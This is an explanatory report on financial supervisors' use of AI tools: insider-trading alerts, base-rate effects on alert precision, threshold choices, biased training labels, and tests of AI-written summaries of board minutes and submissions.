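# Combining AI Alerts and Human Judgement in Financial Supervision While Keeping Regulators Accountable

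## How financial supervisors work and where AI enters

Financial supervision is the continuing monitoring of banks, insurers, brokers and markets by a public authority. Some countries give the whole job to one body, while others divide it. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, monitors the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and how people behave in markets. The technology that authorities use in their own work is called suptech, short for supervisory technology. Suptech includes tools such as data portals and automatic checks on the returns that firms file, so an authority with a suptech tool does not necessarily use artificial intelligence. Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, count 197 authorities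 in 140 countries with at least one suptech tool, up from 54 in 2022.

Prudential supervision concerns whether a firm can survive and pay what it owes. For example, a supervisor might find that a bank's recovery plan depends on selling assets nobody would buy in a crisis, and tell the bank to rewrite it. Conduct supervision concerns how firms treat customers. A team might notice a run of complaints that an insurer is refusing valid claims, and send inspectors. In market surveillance, staff examine trading for signs of abuse, such as heavy buying of a company's shares just before a takeover bid becomes public. Enforcement is the formal process by which an authority investigates a suspected breach and imposes a sanction, such as a fine on the person who bought those shares. Prudential and conduct supervisors deal with the same firms for years and usually get them to make changes by asking.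 Once enforcement starts, the accused has legal rights that a firm in an ordinary supervisory conversation does not have.

### One case from start to finish

Insider trading means buying or selling a security using confidential information that would move its price. Suppose a listed British company announces on a Monday that a rival will buy it for 30% more than its market price. On the Thursday before, a man who had never owned the company's shares put most of his savings into them. His sister-in-law works for the law firm that advised the buyer.

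The FCA has the data before anyone suspects him. His broker must report the purchase by the end of the next working day, with a code that identifies him, as it does for its other clients. He probably does not know about this. After the announcement, the FCA's software compares the week's trades with each account's usual behaviour and puts his purchase on a list. That entry is an alert, an output that marks a firm, person, transaction or document as deserving attention. Alerts can be wrong, so this one is not proof of misconduct.

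An analyst in the surveillance team then triages the list, deciding which entries deserve more work. The analyst might close the entry because a newspaper carried a takeover rumour on the Wednesday and hundreds of people bought, in which case the man never hears of it. Otherwise, the analyst opens an inquiry, asking the company and its advisers who knew about the bid, and asking the broker for account records and recorded calls. The firms must answer, which takes staff time, and the broker learns that the regulator is interested in its client.

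A formal investigation puts a much heavier burden on the man. Senior enforcement staff open it and appoint investigators, who can compel him to hand over documents and answer questions. He needs a lawyer, and the case can run for years. If he works in finance, his employer may suspend him.

The Regulatory Decisions Committee, a body within the FCA whose members took no part in the investigation, decides contested cases. It sends the accused a warning notice with the proposed penalty, hears his answer and, if it is still persuaded by the case, issues a decision notice. The sanction can be a fine, a ban from working in finance, or both, and the FCA publishes it under his name. He can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the FCA, which considers the evidence afresh, and the penalty does not take effect until the tribunal has ruled. Insider dealing is also a crime,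 and the FCA can prosecute it in the criminal courts instead. In the United States, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommend a case and the commissioners vote on it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, a defendant there who faces a civil fine for securities fraud can insist on a jury.

A person under supervision gains rights as the burden on them grows. They can contest a penalty before a judge but not the alert, because they do not know it exists. Authorities have used AI mostly in the early stages, when nobody outside the authority can object.

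### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind is a fixed rule, which many people would not call AI. For example, a supervisor might write a rule to flag any account that bought more than a set amount of a stock in the ten days before a price-sensitive announcement and had not traded it in the previous year. Anyone can read the rule and see why the alert appeared.

A statistical risk score comes from a model trained on past cases. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) classes such models as "classical machine learning" and explains that they adjust their internal parameters until they reliably reproduce the known outcomes of those cases. For insider trading, the cases could be old trades that investigators had either confirmed as suspicious or cleared. The model produces a number or a ranking. For instance, the French prudential authority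 has a tool called Veridic that extracts the features of life insurance products from their documents and ranks the products by complexity (Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, in a study for S&P Global). A score may rest on hundreds of small influences, so the analyst who receives it often cannot say in a sentence why it is high.

Generative models read and write text. Prenio (2025), in *Starting with the basics*, found supervisors using ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and similar products to draft inspection reports, letters to firms and supervisory decision documents. Authorities are also building assistants on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the authority's own documents and the model answers from the results. One authority has a tool that reads auditors' reports on payment companies and grades each company's compliance. Supervisors use these grades to choose which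 companies to examine next and to identify those that should face enforcement.

Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools and choosing each next step. In the insider-trading case, an agent could start from the alert, pull the account's history, search public registers for a link between the buyer and the deal, check whether the press had reported rumours, and write a recommendation to open an inquiry. The FCA already uses agentic AI to detect market abuse, according to Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*. Most agents at other authorities do more routine work, such as summarising meetings or helping programmers.

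In practice, supervisors combine these tools. A rule can raise an alert, a score can move it up the queue, and a language model can write the summary that the analyst reads first.

### How many authorities use AI

Survey estimates of the share of financial authorities using AI in supervision range from 2% to 85%, and two of the highest figures need correcting before any comparison. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a July 2026 brief from CGAP, a think tank housed at the World Bank, says in its headline finding that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging ones use AI-powered suptech. But the body of the brief gives the same percentages for suptech of any kind, with or without AI, as does Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026). The figures almost certainly cover all suptech, because they come from an annual survey, and the equivalent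 figures in its previous edition, Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024), were 75% and 58% and counted authorities with at least one suptech application in operation.

The other correction is a small one to a figure from the yearly benchmark of supervisors run by the trade publication Central Banking. Its *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* states that AI use rose from 24.2% of institutions in 2025 to "more than 75%" in 2026. But 25.7% of the 35 institutions in 2026 reported no AI use, which leaves 74.3%, or 26 institutions. Its *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* records 33 respondents in 2025, so the 24.2% was eight institutions.

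| Source | Date | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | January to March 2025 | 42 authorities | Experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision | 32 (76%), of which 12 already using it |
| Resch, from the State of SupTech Report 2025 | Published December 2025 | 148 authorities | Exploring, piloting or deploying any AI | 67% |
| Fernández and colleagues, from the same report | Published December 2025 | 148 authorities | Limited or sustained deployment of generative AI | 18% |
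| CGAP, from the same report | Published December 2025 | 120 of those authorities, in emerging economies | Piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis | 30% (17% in 2024) |
| CGAP, from the same report | Published December 2025 | Advanced and emerging economies | Any suptech, with or without AI | 85% and 53% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 authorities | Pilot stage or beyond | Classical machine learning 53%, generative AI 52%, agentic AI 28% |
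| Central Banking | 2026 benchmark | 35 institutions | Any AI use in supervision | 74% (24% in 2025) |

Much of the spread in survey figures for AI use depends on where a survey draws the line between trying AI and using it. The State of SupTech Report 2025, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions, is an example. In its breakdown for generative AI, as given by Fernández and colleagues, 30% of authorities were exploring it, 16% were running pilots, 16% had deployed it to a limited extent and 2% had it in sustained use, while the remaining 36% answered that it did not yet apply to their work. The share "using" generative AI is therefore 64% if exploration counts, 34% if the count starts at pilots, 18% if it starts at limited deployment and 2% if it includes only sustained use.

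The survey results also depend on who responded. Prenio, of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed members of a network for sharing experience with suptech, who are probably ahead of other authorities. Central Banking's sample is so small that one institution changes the result by almost three percentage points. If 120 of the 148 authorities in the SupTech survey were in emerging economies, CGAP's 85% for advanced economies is based on about 28 respondents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, whose survey is separate from the SupTech survey though both come from the same university, warns that its participants volunteered and rated themselves. It found that 52% of authorities were at least piloting generative AI, while the SupTech answers add up to 34%. Both figures include pilots, so the gap probably comes from who answered and how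 each questionnaire worded the options.

Summarisation is the top use of AI in Central Banking's 2026 benchmark, which suggests that general-purpose writing assistants account for a good part of the jump from 24% to 74%. AI use is much lower for the work in the insider-trading case. Among the 74 authorities that answered the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance on market surveillance and misconduct detection, 31% were piloting or running AI for this work, and only seven had fully deployed it. The share piloting or running AI to collect evidence was 16%. The 28% figure for agentic AI also needs careful reading, because Fernández and colleagues, who interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities, describe most of this use as experiments with low-risk assistants.

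*Making suptech work* (2025), which draws on data from 112 authorities in 97 countries, also reports that many authorities experiment with suptech but few have moved from pilots to full use. That may be changing quickly. By December 2026, Davis had reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) on agencies that use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

Authorities' internal rules have not kept up with their use of AI. Resch, a staff member of the Cambridge SupTech Lab, reports from the 2025 survey that 37% of authorities have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision and that 3% have their own framework for suptech. A third of authorities do not use AI and may see no need for a framework, so the 37% proves only that at least 4% use or explore AI without one. (Resch also writes that over half lack clear governance structures, which must be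 a looser category.) The 3% is stronger evidence of a gap, because even if every authority in that group uses AI, another 64% use or explore it without a suptech framework of their own. Only 6% carry out regular ethical audits, 5% publish reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions, and 12% require training in ethical AI for developers and users. Fernández and colleagues add that about 18% have a clear AI strategy.

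The data that the tools rely on are also a weak point, with 38% of authorities naming weak data governance as a material barrier, according to the World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026). Authorities are addressing some governance gaps. World Bank staff found in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance report that most emerging-economy authorities without a formal AI policy expected to have one by mid-2026. In November 2026, supervisors still described balancing agility with strong governance as a challenge, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026).

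In the meantime, authorities want people to oversee the use of AI. Resch reports that Marlene Amstad, who chairs the Swiss regulator FINMA, has called for a "human in the loop" in all significant interventions. The phrase means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. The World Bank staff found a consensus among emerging-economy authorities that supervisors must keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them.

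Authorities still have good reason to want these tools. Fernández and colleagues describe a central bank whose AI agent identifies high-risk areas at supervised firms and suggests next steps to analysts. A review that used to take a week now takes less than a day and covers risks that a manual check might miss. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, cut the time needed to analyse a green bond disclosure from four hours to ten minutes. Being able to read every disclosure instead of a sample is a real benefit, but an analyst who spent four hours on a disclosure also read it and formed a view of it.

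Suppose the FCA had handled the takeover case with all four kinds of tool. Software picked the man's trade out of millions, a model scored it, an agent assembled the background and a language model drafted the memo recommending an investigation. An analyst approved the memo and a manager approved the referral, each after reading what the previous step had produced. People were involved throughout, but possibly none of them looked at the trades. Supervisors can still refuse to work this way, since only one authority in Prenio's survey had a generative tool that staff must use to complete a supervisory process. But a supervisor who starts from a machine's summary sees the case as the summary presents it, even if the tool is optional. The authority can cover many more firms and trades than its staff could examine unaided, but the person who signs the decision may no longer be the person who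 judged the case.

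## What an algorithmic alert tells a supervisor

In the takeover case, the alert gave the FCA a reason to look at the man's purchase. An alert differs from a finding, which is an authority's conclusion that someone broke a rule, and from evidence, which makes that conclusion more or less likely to be true. The record of his purchase and the recording of his call to his sister-in-law the night before are evidence. The score that put him on the list compares his trading with other people's. That comparison may help an analyst see that the purchase was unusual, but an investigator who lists "unusual purchase" and "high risk score" as two grounds for suspicion has counted the same fact twice.

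The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has made this distinction publicly for years. Bauguess (2017), then the SEC's acting chief economist, argued in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* that a machine's prediction should not be the sole basis of an enforcement action, and that the agency still needs corroboration such as witness testimony or documents. The agency's chairman took the same position in March 2026, saying that an algorithm may find a pattern but does not weigh credibility or assess intent (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*). This limit matters in the takeover case because trading data do not record what the man knew.

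The rule against relying on an alert alone is a weak safeguard, though, because one phone record alongside the score would satisfy it. It also applies late, when the SEC decides whether to bring a case, while an alert has most of its effect early, when staff choose whom to examine. Both officials add that people must take part at every stage of risk assessment, but at the early stages those people usually start from the list the software made.

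### How software produces an alert

With a fixed rule, a supervisor can see which condition triggered the alert, but not what caused it. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, give a hypothetical example from Brazil, where the central bank's software might issue a warning if the deposits at a bank's branches do not add up to the total the parent bank reported. The bank may be hiding something, or a clerk may have made a mistake. Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper, caution that poor data do not necessarily mean deliberate misreporting. They attribute many errors to missing reporting standards and to supervisors who still collect returns by email.

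An anomaly detector measures how far each case lies from the others and flags the outliers, so it needs no description of misconduct. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom et al., 2020), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes two such systems that the SEC has built to detect insider trading. One of them, ARTEMIS, looks for people who repeatedly trade on inside information. It compares a person's trading with their own history and with records the SEC collected in earlier inquiries.

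The other system, ATLAS, looks for first-time offenders. Staff extract about half a dozen features from each trading record, choosing ones with an intuitive link to insider trading. They train the model only on traders who lost money, and it draws a boundary around that group's behaviour. They then run the traders who made money through the model and treat anyone outside the boundary as suspicious. The idea is that people with inside information rarely lose, so the losers show what trading looks like without it, and winners who were just lucky should look much the same. This method doesn't need proven cases, but a professional who had researched the company well would also make money and trade unlike the losers. An ATLAS alert therefore identifies a profitable trader with unusual habits, and an investigator still has to find out where the profit came from.

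A classifier's alerts depend on past cases. The SEC's Form ADV Fraud Predictor reads the annual filings of investment advisers and marks each adviser as high, medium or low priority. Its last step is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The SEC trained the random forest on advisers whom staff had earlier referred to the enforcement division, so "high priority" means that an adviser resembles those whom staff referred in the past.

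A reviewer who does not know which comparison produced an alert cannot judge what innocent explanation would account for it. Technologists at the SEC told the ACUS researchers that a bare "high risk" label on dozens of pages of disclosures often failed to persuade enforcement staff, who wanted to know which passage had triggered the label and why. Their resistance led the developers to build explanations into the tools.

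### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

How often a tool's alerts are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases examined in which the problem is really present. A supervisor therefore cannot judge how reliable an alert is from the type of tool alone. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000,000 trading episodes, of which 100 are abusive. Its software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent episodes. The analysts receive 10,089 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct.

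The regulator could instead set a stricter threshold, so that only the highest scores trigger an alert. In this invented example, sensitivity falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.05%.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Abuses missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 500 |
| All alerts | 10,089 | about 560 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 10.7% |
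| Review time at 15 minutes an alert | about 2,520 hours | about 140 hours |

The general formula, with every rate written as a fraction, is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent episodes that the software flags, not the share of alerts that are false. Here, 99% of alerts are false at a 1% false-positive rate. Before any alert, the odds that an episode is abusive are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 at the looser threshold and 1,200 at the stricter one. Even a 1,200-fold increase leaves the odds at roughly 1 to 8. For half the alerts to be correct at 60% sensitivity, the software could flag only 60 of the 999,900 innocent episodes.

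Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts when a regulator scans a large population. The FCA searches around 100,000 websites a day for possible scams, according to A-Team Insight's *FCA AI Update 2025* (2025). If its software wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate sites, staff would face about 1,000 false alerts every day.

Regulators can get a higher proportion of true alerts by searching where abuse is more common. If 1,000 of the million episodes were abusive, the stricter threshold would produce 600 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a precision of 55% with no change to the software. The ACUS study describes a similar approach at the SEC. Before anyone uses ARTEMIS to look at traders, language software sorts companies' announcements to find events that may have moved a share price, and an examiner reviews the results. Staff then ask brokers for trading records in that share for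 a limited period. Those records cover far fewer people than the whole market, and a higher proportion of those people are probably insiders.

Human review also helps. Suppose an analyst correctly keeps 95% of the true alerts open and closes 95% of the false ones, which is generous if a long run of false alarms wears down attention. At the looser threshold, about 86 true cases and 500 false ones stay open, so only about 15% of the cases the analyst confirms are true. At the stricter threshold, 57 true cases and 25 false ones stay open, so about 70% of the confirmed cases are true, even though the analyst is equally skilled. A manager who sees "confirmed by analyst" on a file therefore cannot tell how likely the case is to be true without knowing how the regulator set the threshold.

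### Who chooses the threshold

Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches 30 more abuses but adds about 9,500 alerts and 2,380 hours of work, or roughly 79 hours for each extra abuse. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the abuses do, what else the staff could do with the time, and how many innocent people the regulator is willing to put through an inquiry. These are questions of enforcement policy, which a regulator would normally expect senior officials to decide. But in software the threshold is a number in a settings file, and a data scientist or an outside vendor can choose it without anyone recognising it as a policy decision.

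Sometimes nobody chooses the alert threshold. Dohotaru and colleagues explain that supervisors already concentrate on the highest risks because they have too few people to assess every activity at every firm. If an authority ranks its alerts and works down the list until its analysts run out of time, the threshold depends on its budget. If it loses a quarter of its analysts, it stops higher up the list and leaves more abuse uninvestigated, without any official having to sign a decision to enforce the law less.

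Software can also make such choices easier to see. The ACUS study points out that an algorithm makes an agency's priorities explicit, while the judgements of individual investigators are scattered and hard to review. It suggests that some enforcement tools might count as "legislative rules" in US law, which agencies must publish in draft and open to comment. But publication can make evasion easier. A trader who knows the threshold can stay below it, and an adviser who knows which phrases raise a score can leave them out. The study adds that large firms with their own computer scientists are better placed to work out how to avoid alerts, so the alerts may fall more heavily on small firms. An authority can keep the threshold secret for that reason and still record who chose it, what alternatives they considered and how many missed cases they expected.

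### What past enforcement teaches a model

The example assumed a total of 100 abusive episodes, but in practice nobody knows the total. Bauguess contrasts fraud detection with online shopping, where a retailer can check every prediction against a full record of what each customer bought. Fraud is a "latent variable", meaning that it stays hidden until somebody finds it. A regulator has labels only for the cases it investigated, and it did not choose those cases at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

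An invented example shows how an alert can mislead. Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 large advisers and 1,000 small ones, and 5% of each group are breaking the rules. Last year staff examined 300 large advisers and 100 small ones, chosen at random within each group, and found 15 offenders among the large advisers and 5 among the small. A developer trains a classifier on all 2,000 advisers and treats every adviser without a recorded breach as compliant. In these data 1.5% of large advisers and 0.5% of small ones are labelled as offenders, so the model ranks large advisers as riskier. This year the authority spends all 400 of its examinations on large advisers and finds 20 offenders.

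The alerts seem to work, but last year's 400 examinations also found 20 cases. The files now contain 35 cases against large firms and 5 against small ones, and a model trained on them would rate large firms as seven times as risky as small ones. The authority has stopped examining small firms, so its results would not reveal the mistake.

Training the model only on firms that staff had examined would solve this problem, because the examiners in this example picked firms at random. Real examiners follow tips and hunches, so the firms they pick differ from the rest in ways that the data may not record, and the bias comes back. The ACUS study warns of the same "runaway feedback loop" that researchers have found in predictive policing, where arrest data send officers back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the underlying crime rate.

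Anomaly detectors don't need labelled examples, but the way their data was selected still affects what they flag. The records behind ARTEMIS and ATLAS came from requests that SEC staff made to brokers because the staff already suspected something. The software therefore compared people whom staff had once suspected with each other, not with the market as a whole.

Misconduct also changes. When a tax authority starts enforcing against one kind of shelter, advisers design another, and a model trained on the old kind will detect the new one only if the two are similar.

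The SEC's early tests of its tools show how hard it is to escape these limits. In 2017, its model for adviser filings used software to sort the filings by topic and measure how negative their language was, without any labels. A second algorithm combined the results with the outcomes of past examinations to predict which advisers carried unusual risks. Bauguess reported that in tests on past data the model was five times better than random at identifying language that could merit a referral to enforcement. That may have been very useful for planning examinations, but if 2% of all filings merited a referral, only 10% of the flagged ones would. In the trading example, the looser threshold is 89 times better than random, yet 99% of its alerts are false. Bauguess acknowledged the false alarms and noted that a heightened risk often had an innocent explanation.

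A test of ATLAS found that it could identify all or nearly all of the insider trading that the SEC had already proved. This measures sensitivity only for cases that investigators had found without the tool, not for those that nobody found, and a system that flagged every trader would also pass. The SEC ran a more informative test at one regional office, where technologists checked how often examiners confirmed a problem that the Form ADV tool had raised, which indicates the tool's precision. According to the ACUS study, neither test was a proper benchmark, in which the agency would set aside a random sample of firms, investigate them in the traditional way and compare the results with the tool's.

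This is also why a human who reviews only alerts cannot find the abuses the system misses. Suppose an analyst reviews the 560 alerts from the stricter threshold without making a mistake. The analyst finds 60 abuses, but the other 40 are among the 999,440 episodes that triggered no alert. Perfect review would raise precision to 100% but leave sensitivity unchanged, because the analyst can override the system only by closing alerts.

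Cases that the alerts miss have to be found another way, such as through a complaint, a tip from a colleague or a check on a sample of unflagged cases. The SEC experimented with topic modelling to sort its incoming tips, complaints and referrals. This could save time, but a regulator that uses similar models to rank both trades and tips may miss the same people in both.

### Market surveillance today

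The SEC still uses ARTEMIS, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight*. Atkins reports that the SEC also set up an AI task force in August 2025, whose remit includes tools to choose firms for examination and to detect misconduct. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 30 uses of AI in the SEC's inventory for 2024, including one that identifies potentially manipulative trading. The agency's web page on AI, SEC (2024), also offers an inventory for 2025. These inventories show where the agency applies AI, but readers would also need a tool's error rates and threshold to judge its alerts.

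Access to the consolidated audit trail could remove one weakness in the older tools by letting ATLAS and ARTEMIS compare a suspect with the whole market. The ACUS study described this database as highly promising. It covers every quote, order and trade in US shares and options, an estimated 58 billion records a day. However, it would not supply the missing labels, since nobody marks those records as lawful or unlawful. The larger population would also bring back the base-rate problem, because the software would be screening far more innocent trades.

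The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, has gone further in replacing older methods. It began by using machine learning to detect spoofing and layering, in which a trader places orders they do not intend to complete, to mislead others about supply or demand. By January 2022, it had moved most of its surveillance for market manipulation to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers (FINRA, 2022). Software is better suited to detecting spoofing and layering than insider trading, because the orders and cancellations are part of the offence and appear in the data. However, the data do not show whether a trader who cancelled an order meant to deceive others or changed their mind.

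In WatersTechnology's *Finra to Expand Use of Machine Learning for Market Surveillance*, FINRA's chief information officer explained that the plan was for software to handle the cases that are easier to detect so that staff could concentrate on complex ones. This is a sensible use of staff if the complex cases reach them. If staff find those cases by reading the software's alerts, they will get difficult versions of schemes the software can already detect, and they will need another way to find new schemes.

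Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission is also building AI to police its markets. Davis reported in December 2026 on tools for monitoring exposures and communication, a field that includes the National Futures Association, which regulates US derivatives firms, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* covers an event at which ESMA's executive director spoke about the ambitions and the obstacles.

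In 2024, the UK's FCA ran an event where firms and technologists tried using machine learning to detect manipulation that spans several trading venues. In a different field, sanctions screening, the FCA deals with the missing labels by testing banks' software on synthetic data, including names that nearly match the official list. The FCA knows the right answers in advance, so it can count both the misses and the false alarms. A regulator could similarly add invented abuses to its own surveillance data, although this would measure only how well the software finds the kinds of abuse its staff had thought of.

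### What happened after alerts in Brazil

Some of the most detailed evidence on what alerts lead to comes from Brazil. Since the end of 2010, the central bank has run an early-warning application that continuously checks reports from banks and other lenders. It compares each institution with its own past and with similar institutions, and looks for figures that contradict each other. It can warn that a bank's capital has fallen quickly, even if the bank still meets the legal minimum. An analyst in the monitoring unit describes the concern and passes it to the responsible supervisors, who gather more information and then respond with anything from an email to an on-site visit.

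Degryse and colleagues studied 1,285 institutions that lend to companies. Supervisors took such action at 204 of them at least once between 2010 and 2022. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which takes the change at a bank in the 24 months after supervisors acted and subtracts the change over the same period at banks where they had not acted. This removes the effects of permanent differences between banks and of shocks that hit all banks together.

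After supervisors acted, the banks reported about 20% more problem loans and set aside about 20% more for loan losses. The effects faded after 15 to 18 months. Capital ratios and total lending did not change measurably, but the banks became stricter with companies already behind on their payments. Compared with healthier borrowers, these companies received 3–5% less credit, at interest rates about 10% higher and for periods about 15% shorter. Their employment and revenue fell by about 1%, so an alert about a bank can also affect the staff of companies that have never dealt with the supervisor.

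The banks the central bank chose were larger than the others, with thinner capital and lower profits, and a bank that triggers a warning may already be heading for trouble. Degryse and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the supervisors acted. Their results held when they compared each bank with a similar one, and they found no effect when they substituted invented dates for the real ones. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the supervisors' action changed what banks did.

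The 20% rise in reported problem loans does not show that the alerts were correct. Banks may have been hiding bad loans that the software caught. There is some support for this, since the affected banks downgraded their riskiest borrowers to ratings closer to those that other lenders gave the same companies. But very few of the alerts concerned loans, and banks that the supervisors had not contacted also reported 12% more problem loans if another bank in their municipality had been contacted. Degryse and colleagues attribute the results to moral suasion, meaning that banks become more careful when they learn what the supervisor can notice. If they are right, a mistaken alert might have much the same effect as a correct one, so the rise cannot be used to measure the alerts' precision.

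*RegTech and SupTech in Central Banks* (Starling Insights, 2026) reports that the central bank has since added machine learning, which it uses every day to filter balance-sheet anomalies that could point to fraud, money laundering or a cyberattack. The estimates for 2010 to 2022 may not apply to these alerts, especially if supervisors find them harder to explain to a bank. The earlier effects came mainly from cases that experienced supervisors handled. These supervisors may have been better at explaining the concern, as Degryse and colleagues suggest, or may have received the more serious cases. The study compares banks that supervisors contacted with banks that they did not, and all the supervisors had the software, so it cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effect of a call from an experienced supervisor.

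## AI-written summaries and drafts in supervisory files

In Brazil, an analyst who received a warning about a bank had to describe the concern before passing it to the bank's supervisors. Language models can now write that description, summarise the bank's documents and draft the letter to its managers. An alert shows supervisors where to look, but they often rely on a summary instead of looking for themselves, because it supplies the facts they will use to reach a judgement.

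A summary also has no threshold or score. An official who doubts an alert can ask how high the score was and how often such alerts are right. A two-page summary of a 60-page document involves hundreds of small choices about what to leave out, but it has no comparable figures for an official to check. The closest equivalent to a threshold is the prompt, the written instruction to the model, which an analyst may type without anyone else seeing it.

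Suppose a supervisor wants to know how well a bank's board controls risk. The minutes of one meeting, invented for this example, include this passage:

> The chief executive proposed raising the limit on commercial property loans from 20% to 30% of lending, as two competitors had done. Ms Okafor, who chairs the risk committee, objected that the stress test assumed a fall in property prices of only 10%. She asked the board to wait for a new test. The board approved the proposal by six votes to one.

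A language model summarises it as follows:

> The board discussed competition and stress testing, and approved an increase in the commercial property limit from 20% to 30%.

Everything in the summary is true. But supervisors read board minutes partly to see whether directors challenge management, and here the director responsible for risk did so and lost the vote. Someone who read only the summary would think the board had considered the risk and agreed.

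The model could have made two other kinds of error. It could have invented something, such as a decision to commission a new stress test, which a reviewer would not find in the minutes. It could also have changed the emphasis by spending three sentences on the competitors and ending with a remark that one director had a question about modelling. A reviewer who compared the summary with the minutes would see that the model had played down the objection, although reviewers might disagree about how much space it deserved.

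Omission is the hardest error to notice because it leaves no sentence to check. Reviewers usually take a statement from the summary and look for it in the source. A reviewer who looked up the 20% and 30% limits would find both in the first sentence of the minutes, and might read no further. The omission then carries over into later documents. If the model drafts a letter to the bank from its own summary, the letter won't include a question about the stress test, and the manager who signs it will have no reason to think anything is missing.

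### What supervisors use the tools for

Prenio sorts most of the generative tools in the Financial Stability Institute's 2025 survey into three categories. Basic document processing covers drafting, editing, translating and summarising, mostly with publicly available products. Knowledge management means searching an authority's own rules and past decisions. For example, one authority is building a chatbot on past rulings in disputes between financial firms and their customers, so staff can treat similar cases alike. In document review, the software itself assesses whether a firm's documents comply with the rules.

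In early 2025, most of the tools in use did basic document processing. Those in development were spread fairly evenly across the three categories, and experiments were mainly in knowledge management and document review. Authorities were therefore moving towards uses in which omissions matter more. Document review is meant to save supervisors from reading the document, whereas a supervisor who asks for help with a letter usually knows the case.

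One document review tool in development would analyse board minutes to show how far each director dominates the discussion, map the topics and the diversity of opinion, and track how each director's engagement changes between meetings. In the invented case, this could work better than a general summary because the tool would be designed to detect disagreement. But Ms Okafor spoke only once, so a measure of dominance might rank her among the least important people present.

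Another authority is developing a tool for reviewing recovery plans, which describe how a bank would restore its finances in a crisis. The tool checks whether a plan contains specific elements, gives reasons for its findings and marks points that need further review. Supervisors make the final evaluation. They can see an empty row in a table more easily than a missing sentence, so a fixed list of elements gives some protection against omissions, but only of items that someone thought to include.

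The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has tools for several of these jobs. Medusa lets inspectors search supervisory findings and the measures that followed them. The consultancy iason describes Athena as a document search and summarisation tool. According to Thomson Reuters, Athena also translates supervisory documents and combines them with information from the media. The same Thomson Reuters report gives an earlier count of 14 applications and platforms built by the ECB, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national authorities. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin (2025), has its own assistant, called RAGulator. The number of users shows that staff find such tools worth opening, but gives little indication of how often the tools leave out something important.

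### How the tools have performed in tests

Authorities can build these tools quickly. *Gen AI in action* (Hoffmann, El Dimachki and colleagues, 2025) describes an event in June 2024 at which teams from 15 central banks and other institutions spent three and a half days building prototypes, including one to summarise banks' reports and assess the banks' finances. Testing a summariser properly takes longer, because somebody has to read the same documents without it.

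The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, has tested AI-written summaries. According to ASIC's account, quoted by interest.co.nz, it hired Amazon Web Services to run the trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024. The documents were public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Riotact (2024) reports that the trial used Meta's Llama2-70B model, with a prompt to focus on references to ASIC.

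Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority summarised the same submissions as the model. Reviewers, who did not know that AI had written some of the summaries, scored them all on coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation, and how well they identified recommendations. The staff scored 81% and the model 47%, with the staff ahead on every criterion and every submission, according to press coverage reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. The model did especially badly at finding references to ASIC in a long document, even though the prompt had asked it to focus on them.

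According to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, the reviewers found all three kinds of error: some summaries contained analysis that was not in the submission, some missed its central point, and some gave minor points prominence. The model scored highest on coherence, with 10 points out of 15. Coherence can make the other errors harder to notice, because it gives a reader little reason to go back to the original.

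ASIC ended the experiment. Its chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the summaries were bland rather than misleading, according to IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test*. But a bland summary can mislead a supervisor if it leaves out the main point.

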